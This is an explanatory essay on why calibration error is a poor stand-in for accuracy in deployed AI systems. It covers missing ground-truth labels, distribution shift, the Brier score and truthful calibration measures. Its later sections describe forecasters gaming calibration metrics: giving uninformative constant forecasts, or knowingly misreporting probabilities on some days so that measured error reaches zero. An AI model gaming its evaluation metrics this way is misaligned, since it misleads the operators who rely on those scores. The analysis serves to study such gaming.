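# Calibration as a stand-in for accuracy in deployed AI systems

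## What accuracy and calibration measure, and why both need correct answers

Calibration is a property of probabilistic forecasts. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey, gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which they forecast a 60% chance of rain. The idea is old in the forecasting literature. It matters for AI because most AI systems can attach a probability to each answer, and the people who run them would like to know how reliable those probabilities are.

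An operator usually wants to know how often a system is right, and working that out requires correct answers to compare with the system's own. Once the system is in use, correct answers often arrive late, cost too much or never appear, while the system's probabilities come with every output at almost no extra cost. Judging the system by those probabilities instead would be justified if they were calibrated, but checking calibration also requires correct answers.

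The correct answer or actual outcome against which someone scores an output goes by the name of ground truth, or label. For a spam filter, the label is whether the message really was spam; for a credit model, whether the borrower repaid. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. Confidence is the probability a system attaches to its own output being correct, and calibration is the match between confidence and the share correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

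P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a system is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is defined over groups of answers, so it doesn't specify which 80.

In a simple classifier, confidence is the highest probability the system assigns to any possible answer. For large language models, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model gives to the pieces of text it produces, the confidence it states on request ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. The same model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. Calibration also depends on how the request is worded. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), o3's calibration error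 on simple maths problems fell from 24% to 9% when the prompt also asked the model to explain its confidence score, while its accuracy hardly changed (96.7% to 96.9%). So a calibration figure describes a system together with one way of reading its confidence, on one set of questions.

### Expected calibration error

No real system is perfectly calibrated, so people measure how far off it is. The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues sort the answers into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share correct. Then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

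ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | acc(m) − conf(m) |

Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, conf(m) is the average confidence in that bin, and acc(m) is the share of its answers that are correct.

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions.

| System | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 0 |
| B | 99% | 500 | 480 | 96% | 0.03 |
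| B | 90% | 500 | 420 | 84% | 0.06 |

System A has an accuracy of 70% and an ECE of 0. System B has an accuracy of 90% and an ECE of 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.045. A is better calibrated, but most users would still want B because it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, while A makes 300. A is a constant forecaster, which gives every input the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that such a forecaster is calibrated.

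Anyone with B's outputs can count the answers in each bin and average their confidence, but calculating acc(m) requires comparing each answer with its label. Without labels, the operator still knows that 500 answers have 99% confidence and 500 have 90%. If 495 of the first group and 450 of the second are correct, ECE is 0. If none are correct, ECE is 0.945. The confidence scores are the same in both cases and are consistent with any ECE in between.

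Overall accuracy is not enough to measure calibration either. Suppose system C gives 500 answers at 90% confidence, of which 400 are right, and 500 at 60%, of which 350 are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, but it is 10 points too confident in the first bin and 10 points too cautious in the second, so its ECE is 0.10. Calculating this requires knowing the share of correct answers in each bin. A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the answers are binned. Putting all 1,000 answers into a single bin would reduce C's ECE to 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

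This is how things stand for an operator who has a batch of new outputs and no labels:

| Quantity | Computable without labels? | Value for system B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Yes | 94.5% |
| Spread of confidence | Yes | half at 99%, half at 90% |
| Agreement with another model | Yes, with that model's answers | depends on the other model |
| Accuracy | No | 90% |
| Calibration error | No | 0.045 |

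Using agreement between models to estimate accuracy doesn't remove the need for correct answers. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, examined a method that estimates a network's error rate from how often separately trained networks disagree. The estimate is guaranteed to be good when the networks, taken together, are calibrated on the new data. Checking that requires labels for the new data, which is why Kirsch and Gal call the approach circular. Calibration on one dataset also may not carry over to the next. They found that it got worse as the networks disagreed more, which is when an operator would most want the estimate.

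### Two ways to use calibration as a stand-in

People put calibration in the place of accuracy in two ways, and the two can fail separately.

One way to use calibration as a stand-in for accuracy is to treat a low calibration error as a mark of quality. The error is measured on reference data, the older labelled data used to test the system and adjust its confidence. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, lists calibration error beside accuracy. In late 2026 the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%, and the runner-up had 46.5% and 20%. As with A and B, the more accurate system had the higher calibration error. (The leaderboard squares the gaps before averaging them, so its figures are not directly comparable with ECE.) The risk is that a reader who sees only the calibration error will infer accuracy from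 it. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the calibration column measures only how poorly a model estimates its own correctness after answering.

The figure also changes with the questions. Han and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam and on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems, using the same kind of squared calibration error as the leaderboard:

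| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GSM8K | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |
| o1 | GSM8K | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |
| o3 | Humanity's Last Exam | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |
| o1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |

On the easy problems, o1 and o3 are about equally accurate, but o1 looks far better calibrated. On the hard problems, o3 looks better calibrated, but this doesn't show that it could tell its good answers from its bad ones. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's stated confidence with random numbers, its calibration error was 36%, about the same as before.

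*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a more drastic case. It tests a probe (a small add-on classifier) meant to signal when a video model has seen enough footage to answer a question. The probe's ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on data similar to the data used to develop it, but 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Fixing the probe required labels from that benchmark. An operator without any would have had only the earlier, reassuring figure and no way to make the same fix.

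The other way to use calibration is to average the confidence scores over the latest batch and take the result as the system's current accuracy. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is right on average if the system is calibrated on that batch. The method gives 70% for system A, which is exact, and 94.5% for system B, which is 4.5 points too high. The operator assumes the system is calibrated on the batch without measuring it, usually because an earlier measurement showed good calibration.

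The longer a model runs unchanged, the further its confidence can drift from its accuracy. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), a model trained on Telegram data from January ran unchanged until May. Over those months, its average confidence fell from 78.8% to 75.8%, while its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 65.4%. An operator watching only confidence would have seen a drop of three points and missed a 21-point loss of accuracy. In a parallel test on Reddit data from 2019 to 2022, confidence also moved in the right direction, falling as error rose, but again by only a small fraction of the change in accuracy.

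### Covariate shift and concept shift

Whether an old calibration result still holds depends on what has changed since. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, if a company opens a branch in Madrid, its spam filter may start to receive more mail in Spanish, though any given message is as likely to be spam as it was before. In concept shift, that relation changes. For example, a text about a waiting parcel used to come from the courier, but after fraudsters copy it word for word, the same text is usually spam.

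Covariate shift can ruin calibration even if no message changes meaning. Suppose that, among answers with 90% confidence, the filter is right on 95% of the English messages and 70% of the Spanish ones. If four in five of these messages are English, the share correct is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, and the filter is calibrated at that level. If half are Spanish, the share correct falls to 82.5%, but the filter still reports 90% confidence.

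The operator can see the Spanish mail arriving, but concept shift may cause no visible change in the inputs. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated both kinds of change on about 590,000 records from a fraud-detection dataset. Monitors that used no labels detected the covariate shift in every test window. As theory predicts, they missed the concept shift when the inputs kept their old distribution, since nothing they could measure had changed. Fraudsters try to create this situation when they make their transactions look like everyone else's. The model's confidence doesn't reveal the shift either, and Solozobov notes that estimates based on it are then typically too high.

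Several methods produce calibration figures, or corrections, for new data without labels for that data. Each assumes something that labels would otherwise have shown. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. For the spam filter, this means counting the old Spanish messages more heavily, which recovers the 82.5% if the change is covariate shift. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) also reweights old examples, but by their correct answers. It assumes label shift, meaning that spam becomes more or less common while spam and genuine mail each look as they did before.

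*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model instead. In its example, one forecaster gives 10% for half the cases and 70% for the rest, which implies an overall rate of 40%. A second forecaster, known to be calibrated, gives 50% every time, so the first must be miscalibrated. This can be established without observing any outcomes. Using original language models as the reference for their chat-tuned versions, Kong and colleagues cut ECE by more than 40% on common benchmarks. The method depends on the second model being calibrated, which they state as an assumption and suggest supporting with prior knowledge or a small labelled sample.

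In general, the new data cannot reveal which assumption is right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the same labelled old data and unlabelled new data can fit two different error rates, one under covariate shift and the other under label shift. In an invented example, a filter marks every message with a link as spam. Of 1,000 old messages, 500 were spam and 500 were genuine. Links appeared in 450 of the spam messages and 150 of the genuine ones, so the filter was wrong 200 times, an error rate of 20%. Now 1,000 new messages arrive without labels, and 780 of them have a link.

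Under either kind of shift, the operator sees 780 messages with a link and 220 without. Under covariate shift, a quarter of the messages with a link are still genuine, and an eighth of those without one are still spam. The filter therefore wrongly flags 195 genuine messages and misses about 27 spam messages, an error rate of 22%. Under label shift, 90% of spam and 30% of genuine mail still carry a link, so 780 links must come from 800 spam messages and 200 genuine ones. The filter then misses 80 spam messages and wrongly flags 60 genuine ones, an error rate of 14%. Compared with the old test, the filter has become less accurate under covariate shift but more accurate under label shift.

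## Why correct answers are missing after deployment

An operator could find out which of those two error rates is right by marking a few hundred of the new messages as spam or genuine. This is easy because most people can recognise spam. Many other systems make predictions that take longer to check, and some make predictions that nobody will ever check.

People who monitor AI systems describe missing correct answers as a common problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as report AI 800-4, lists a lack of high-quality ground truth as a barrier to checking whether a system still works as intended. It quotes a paper that describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in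 April and May 2025, with about 200 experts from companies and universities and others from more than ten federal agencies. Because it records what experts said and wrote, it can't show how many systems have the problem.

### Outcomes that arrive late

When a bank uses a model to predict whether a borrower will repay, the correct answer doesn't exist yet. Under the international Basel rules, a borrower is normally in default once a payment is more than 90 days late. If the first payment is due a month after the loan, even a borrower who never pays anything won't be in default for about four months. If the model predicts whether a borrower will default within 12 months, the bank has to wait a full year to check all its predictions for the loans it made in January. By then the economy may have changed, and the bank will have made another year of loans using the same model.

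Early labels are also misleading, because a borrower can default in month four but can't complete a year of payments until the year is over. Suppose a model predicts that 1,000 borrowers will repay, and 50 of them eventually default, 10 within four months. The model's accuracy on these loans is 95%. After four months, the only settled cases are the 10 defaults, all of which the model got wrong, so the bank measures an accuracy of 0%. If it instead counts everyone who hasn't defaulted as a correct prediction, it measures 99%.

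### Labels that need an expert

In radiology the delay can be much shorter, because the correct answer, such as whether the patient has a visible lung nodule, already exists on the day of the scan. But a trained person has to determine it, and their time is expensive. This problem affects a large share of medical AI, since 777 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2024 were for radiology.

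That count comes from *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), for which Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists between April and June 2024, ten in Europe and six in the United States. They had identified 36 candidates with experience of AI or an interest in it, but 17 didn't reply and three declined. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and Chow sorted the transcripts by theme.

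Ten of the 16 were not monitoring their AI at all. Many of their projects were still in early validation, so this is weak evidence that hospitals using AI routinely neglect monitoring. It also means most of the methods the radiologists described came from their first evaluation of a tool, which they saw as a possible basis for monitoring later.

The most common method was to compare the AI's output with the radiologist's written report in old cases. This is simple but slow. Some radiologists saved wrong or interesting cases for later review, using a folder in the image archive, a form behind a QR code or a secure upload to the vendor. Two had sent surveys to groups such as referring doctors and patients. Where the AI measured something, such as the outline of the heart, staff checked the measurement and corrected it if necessary. One radiologist in the United States used language-processing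 software to extract the diagnosis from each report, so that a computer could do the comparison. Others distrusted this approach because the software can misinterpret an ambiguous report, and its errors would then be mixed with the AI's.

The cases that radiologists flag by hand can't be used to measure an AI's accuracy. Some hospitals put a button on the screen for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, but one participant objected that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 scans, and the radiologists click on 40 of its 50 errors but only 60 of its correct results. The AI is right in 60% of the clicked cases, although its accuracy is 95%. Similarly, a participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues ran said that most users ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

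Even a complete set of reports is only a substitute for ground truth. Radiologists make mistakes, and a radiologist who has seen the AI's output before writing the report is not an independent check on it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible case of this second problem, found during a test of a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts in Britain. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform. The platform tracks the incoming images, the AI's outputs and how often human readers agree with them, all without routine labelling. Four readers at each site reviewed 18 chest X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one site but rose over time at the other.

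The AI can't have improved, since the vendors made no updates during the study and the X-rays came from a fixed random sample. Luis and colleagues suggest that the readers were developing automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. An operator who measured accuracy by agreement with humans would have concluded that the AI was getting better.

The radiologists most often complained of a lack of time and staff. One reported doing the work unpaid. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

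Sometimes a label exists but the people who need it can't access it. Vendors of medical AI are legally required to follow up on their products, but a hospital's data rules may keep them from seeing the patient records. Rao and colleagues describe the same obstacle outside medicine, where usage records may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

### Outcomes that exist only for accepted cases

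Some labels are missing because the system's own decision prevented the outcome. A bank sees repayment only from the people it lends to, so it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Late labels arrive eventually, and a hospital with enough money can pay for expert ones, but neither time nor money can recover an outcome that never happened.

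Suppose 1,000 people apply for a bank loan, and the model predicts that 700 will repay and 300 will default. The bank lends to the 700, and 665 of them repay. On the cases with known outcomes, the model's accuracy is 95%. If all 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, its accuracy on the whole group is 96.5%. If all of them would have repaid, it is 66.5%. The bank's records are the same in both cases because they show which borrowers defaulted but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

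Calibration has the same gap, because the bank can compare predicted and actual repayment only for people above its cut-off. If it later lowers the cut-off to lend more, the new borrowers will have scores for which it has never made that comparison. Even if its predictions were very well calibrated for the old borrowers, it can't assume they will be for the new ones.

Lenders estimate the missing outcomes with methods they call reject inference. A simple version assumes that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar records. This assumption can fail if a loan officer refused people for reasons that the records don't contain, such as a doubtful answer in an interview. To test it, the bank would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and it would lose some of that money.

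The same problem occurs outside banking. A card company that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent, and a patient cleared by a screening test usually doesn't have the biopsy that could prove the test wrong. Even when an outcome is recorded, acting on the prediction can change it, as when a bank offers easier terms to a borrower it expects to struggle.

### Text with no single correct answer

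People at least agree on what a correct answer would be for loans and X-rays, but often not for the text that language models write. A sentence can have many good translations, and a report can have many good summaries. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that this makes both correctness and confidence harder to define. When there is one right answer, the model's probability for that answer can serve as its confidence. But when a hundred wordings would do, its probability for any one of them may be tiny, even if nearly all of its probability goes to wordings with the same meaning. Researchers have tried grouping answers by meaning and adding up the probabilities in each group, but there is no standard way of doing this.

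Machine translation researchers have long had to work around missing correct answers. In tests, they can compare a system's output with a human translation, although a good translation may differ from it. In live use there is usually no human translation, so researchers build models that predict translation quality without one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend these predictions as a confidence signal, but someone still has to check them against human judgements.

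Labeling an output right or wrong also requires choosing what to count. Suppose an assistant condenses each patient's record into ten statements, and in every summary nine are right and one gives the wrong dose of a drug. Its accuracy is 90% if reviewers score each statement, but 0% if they accept only summaries without errors. Reading more summaries won't settle which figure to use, because both are counted correctly. The operator has to decide which rule matches the way doctors will use the summaries, and until then "90% confident" has no clear meaning either.

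### Why operators turn to confidence

Confidence scores avoid most of these difficulties for systems that classify cases or predict events. The loan model produces its probability on the day of the application, a year before the bank can know the outcome. It also produces one for applicants the bank refuses. Confidence is also much faster to measure than accuracy. If a hospital runs 10,000 X-rays a week through an AI and a radiologist needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 500 hours, while a computer can average the confidence scores in well under a second.

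Confidence also has the advantage of being in the same units as accuracy. A monitor that compares new X-rays with old ones can raise an alarm when a hospital replaces its scanner, but it doesn't estimate how many extra mistakes to expect. An average confidence of 94% looks like an estimate of accuracy, so a manager can compare it with a target of 90% and decide that the system is fine.

These advantages are greatest where the evidence for calibration is weakest. If a calibration check depends on a year of repayments, the bank's newest check is at least a year old, and for refused applicants it has no check at all. Participants in the NIST workshops named a closely related problem, the streetlight effect, which is the tendency to search where data are easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. They also named Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical pattern tends to break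 down once people use it for control. Rao and colleagues report both as major challenges in monitoring, though the participants were discussing the choice of metrics in general, not confidence in particular.

### How common the practice is

Operators can buy or download tools that estimate accuracy from confidence. Dataiku's *Predictive Model Maintenance for Binary Classification*, a tutorial for users of the company's data-science software, explains how to do this with a method from NannyML, which makes monitoring software. The tutorial's reason for estimating accuracy is that a model's performance may already have deteriorated by the time labels arrive. Users can have the software repeat the estimate at every evaluation and retrain the model automatically if the result is poor. The tutorial assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated and that there is no concept shift, but only new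 labels could confirm these assumptions. Dataiku's evaluation tool has built-in measures of changes in the data, but users have to add the accuracy estimate themselves with a short piece of code.

None of this shows how many operators use such estimates. The interviews with radiologists suggest that the practice was rare in that field in 2024. Nearly all the methods they described compare the AI with a human, and Chow and colleagues note the lack of statistical monitoring. One participant wanted to watch for changes in the AI's outputs without using ground truth, and four thought such methods could supplement the others. But 16 radiologists, most of whom had no AI in full routine use, can't represent hospitals in general, let alone banks or software companies.

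Developers of language models seem to pay little attention even to measured calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine included results on dozens of tests, but none included a calibration figure, though an earlier report on GPT-4 had. The researchers describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review also covers only what developers publish, which may differ from what they measure internally or what their customers monitor.

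The missing calibration figures weaken the idea that calibration has generally replaced accuracy as a mark of quality, since a developer that publishes only accuracy isn't making that substitution. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that researchers rely on models' confidence without checking its calibration when they use one model to grade another, generate training data with a model or choose which examples to label next. Systems that chain several models together can also use confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. An operator who relies on the confidence of one of the nine models has no calibration figure from these reports to support doing so.

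The evidence shows that tools for judging accuracy by confidence exist, and that operators have a motive to use them because labels are hard to get. But neither Rao and colleagues nor Chow and colleagues count how many operators judge accuracy this way, so the evidence on prevalence is thin.

### What the rules require

Regulators in Europe and the United States want companies to monitor AI systems in use, but none of the main rules and guidance explicitly requires them to measure accuracy against correct answers. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, in the chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. It names no metric and neither accepts nor excludes estimates made without labels. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy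 Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements against which providers must judge performance to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Official guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2027. In the United States, the FDA advises makers of AI medical devices to have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, but this advice is a nonbinding recommendation in a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. In September 2025 the agency was still looking for practical ways to measure such performance and asked the public for suggestions, as Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation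 of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports. US bank regulators come closest to asking for measured accuracy. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, includes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes as part of validation. But the form of that comparison may depend on what data a bank has, departing from the guidance does not by itself expose a bank to a penalty, and the guidance does not cover generative AI.

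## Why a low calibration error does not show high accuracy

Even if the missing labels arrive and a system's calibration error turns out to be low, its accuracy can still be only 70%, as with system A. A low calibration error also doesn't show whether the system can distinguish one case from another.

### The parts of the Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, covers more. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

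Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% adds a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Grouping the cases by forecast splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (fₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (oₖ − o)²
- uncertainty = o × (1 − o)

Here nₖ is the number of cases with forecast fₖ, oₖ is the share of those cases in which the event happened, and o is the base rate, the share of all cases in which it happened. Reliability is a squared calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

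Suppose two forecasters predict an event with a base rate of 30%. One always says 30%. The other says 80% whenever the event is going to happen and 10% whenever it isn't.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 80% or 10% | 0.019 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.019 |

For the second forecaster, reliability is 0.3 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.019, and resolution is 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21. If a forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", the constant forecaster is right 70% of the time and the second is always right. But the constant forecaster has an ECE of 0 and the second has an ECE of 0.13, so ranking them by calibration error puts the less accurate one first.

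The second forecaster's fault is also easier to repair. Once the labels show that the event always follows an 80% forecast and never follows a 10% forecast, a user can read the 80% as 100% and the 10% as 0%, which lowers the Brier score to 0. Relabelling doesn't help the constant forecaster, who gives the same number in every case. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that a similar repair works while the forecasts are still coming in. The user, who must know the earlier outcomes, replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least its calibration part, whatever the sequence of events.

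A single Brier score can also hide how well a forecaster separates events from non-events. *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability* (Torabian and Urner, 2024) uses the example of a forecaster who is always just on the right side of 50%. If the base rate is 50% and the forecaster says 51% before every event and 49% otherwise, accuracy is 100%, but the Brier score is 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Only the score's separate components show that resolution is perfect and that the whole penalty comes from poor calibration.

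### Calibration without knowledge

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day well calibrated but "clearly useless". They compare calibrated forecasters by a property called refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who heard only A's forecasts could imitate B's by adding random noise. Someone who heard perfect forecasts could ignore them and always say 30%, but the perfect forecasts can't be recovered from a constant 30%. The constant forecaster is therefore the least refined calibrated forecaster, and one who always correctly says 0% or 100% is the most refined.

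Many pairs of calibrated forecasters can't be ranked without knowing what the forecasts are for. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and Carla and Dan are both perfectly calibrated. Carla says 0% on four days in ten and 50% on the rest, while Dan says 100% on one day in eight and 20% on the rest. A roofer who needs a guaranteed dry day should listen to Carla, and a farmer who will sow only if rain is certain should listen to Dan. Calibration error can't help either of them choose, because it is 0 for both forecasters.

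Better forecasts can even have a higher calibration error. DeGroot and Fienberg note that averaging two calibrated forecasters can produce an uncalibrated one. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Averaging a forecaster who always says 30% with a perfect one gives forecasts of 65% on rainy days and 15% on dry days. Every forecast is closer to the outcome than the constant 30% was. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to about 0.05, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.21.

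The constant forecaster has to know the base rate, but Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing it. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can always prevent calibration. For example, the opponent can send rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and dry weather otherwise, so that every forecast is at least 50 points too low or too high. If the forecaster chooses between forecasts at random, the opponent can no longer predict them, and the forecaster can bring forecasts and frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the weather.

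Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short version of the proof:

1. Let the forecaster use only round values, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and count the calibration score as the forecaster's loss and Nature's gain.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the odds by which Nature picks each day's weather. Announcing those odds, rounded to the nearest allowed value, would keep the calibration score low.
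3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player in such a game who may randomise can guarantee the same result without knowing the opponent's strategy.
4. So there is a randomised rule that keeps the expected calibration score low on every possible sequence of weather. Finer round values make it lower still.

The rule uses past outcomes but no meteorology. Yet in the long run, a forecaster who followed it would be as well calibrated as one who knew the true chance of rain each day.

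Stricter checks of the same kind don't solve the problem. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, although rain is certain after two dry days. An examiner could add a check for days that follow two dry ones, but Foster and Vohra report that for any countable list of such checks, some forecasting method can satisfy them all without knowledge of the subject. They also describe a more general theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni, which covers every pass-or-fail test that ends after a finite time and reliably passes forecasters who know the true probabilities. For each such test, someone who knows nothing can use a method that passes just as reliably.

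The theorem is about judging a single forecaster, so it doesn't rule out comparing two forecasters on the same days. Foster and Hart imagine that it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, while the other always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. But no single Brier score could serve as a pass mark for every forecasting task, because someone who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads also scores 0.25.

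### Why honest forecasts can get a worse score

In those examples, the constant forecaster ties with better-informed ones on calibration, and in a finite sample it can beat them. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who reports the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error. ECE is not truthful, and neither was any other calibration measure they knew of. Under any of these measures, replacing all of a forecaster's predictions with their average never raises the measured error and often lowers it.

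Suppose a hospital picks 1,000 patients at random from a population with ten equally common risk groups, whose chances of falling ill are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. One doctor knows these risks and reports them honestly. Another tells everyone 50%. Both doctors are calibrated, so their ECE would be 0 in an unlimited sample. (With forecasts of an event, ECE compares each forecast with the share of cases in which the event happened.)

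The honest doctor's forecasts fall into ten bins of about 100 patients. In each bin, the share who fall ill typically differs from the forecast by a few percentage points by chance, which produces an ECE of about 0.03. The other doctor has one bin of 1,000 patients, where high and low deviations largely cancel out, and gets an ECE of about 0.01. The less useful doctor therefore looks better calibrated, and anyone paid or trained for a low ECE has a reason to forecast the same way.

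The honest doctor looks worse when making finer distinctions between patients. When every patient has a slightly different risk and a separate bin, a forecast of 40% will be off by 60 points if the patient falls ill and by 40 if not. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that, for this kind of reason, no finite sample is enough to estimate ECE without bins.

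Hartline and colleagues propose a measure called averaged two-bin calibration error. It works as follows:

1. Choose a boundary at random between 0 and 1, and put the forecasts below it in one bin and the rest in another.
2. In each bin, add up the differences between forecast and outcome, then square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by n², where n is the number of cases.
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

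Unlike ordinary binned measures, this one does not divide by bin size. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Chance therefore adds the same expected amount to the error however the forecasts are binned, so a forecaster gains nothing by putting them in fewer bins. The rest of the expected error depends on how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities, and it is zero for an honest forecaster who knows them. In the hospital example, the expected error is 0.00017 for the honest doctor and 0.00025 for the one who always says 50%. This measure correctly ranks the honest doctor as better, but the hospital still needs to know which patients fell ill to calculate it.

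Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extend this approach to systems that choose among many answers. They find that confidence creates an extra problem, because a system can choose which answer to be judged on. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and another with a 10% chance. A system that names the first with 60% confidence is calibrated, and so is one that rates all ten as equally likely and names the second with 10% confidence. The second system has a lower expected squared error, 0.09 against 0.24, because its answer is wrong 90% of the time, which makes the outcome easier to predict. To make the measure of confidence calibration truthful, Lu and colleagues had to add a small penalty for wrong answers, so it now partly measures accuracy.

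Lu and colleagues also tested the measures on image classifiers that sort photographs into 100 categories. In 40 training runs of one small network, changing the number of bins could reverse the relation between ordinary calibration error and accuracy, so that more accurate classifiers looked worse calibrated. With the truthful measures, lower calibration error went with higher accuracy for every number of bins tried. But the theory behind the truthful measures applies to systems that are already close to calibrated, as these classifiers were after adjustment. Lu and colleagues warn that language models are often not close to calibrated after their later stages of training, so the truthful measures may not rank them by accuracy.

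Truthful measures of this kind also assume that all forecasts come before any outcomes. A live system usually learns some outcomes between forecasts, which gives it another way to lower its ECE. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, which works like this with 900 days. The chance of rain is 50% on each of the first 300 days, the next 300 days are sure to be dry, and the last 300 are sure to be wet. The forecaster knows all this. If it rains on 160 of the first 300 days, an honest forecaster who said 50% on those days ends with an ECE of about 0.011. A dishonest forecaster also says 50% on 20 of the dry days. It has then rained on 160 of the 320 days with a 50% forecast, so the ECE is 0.

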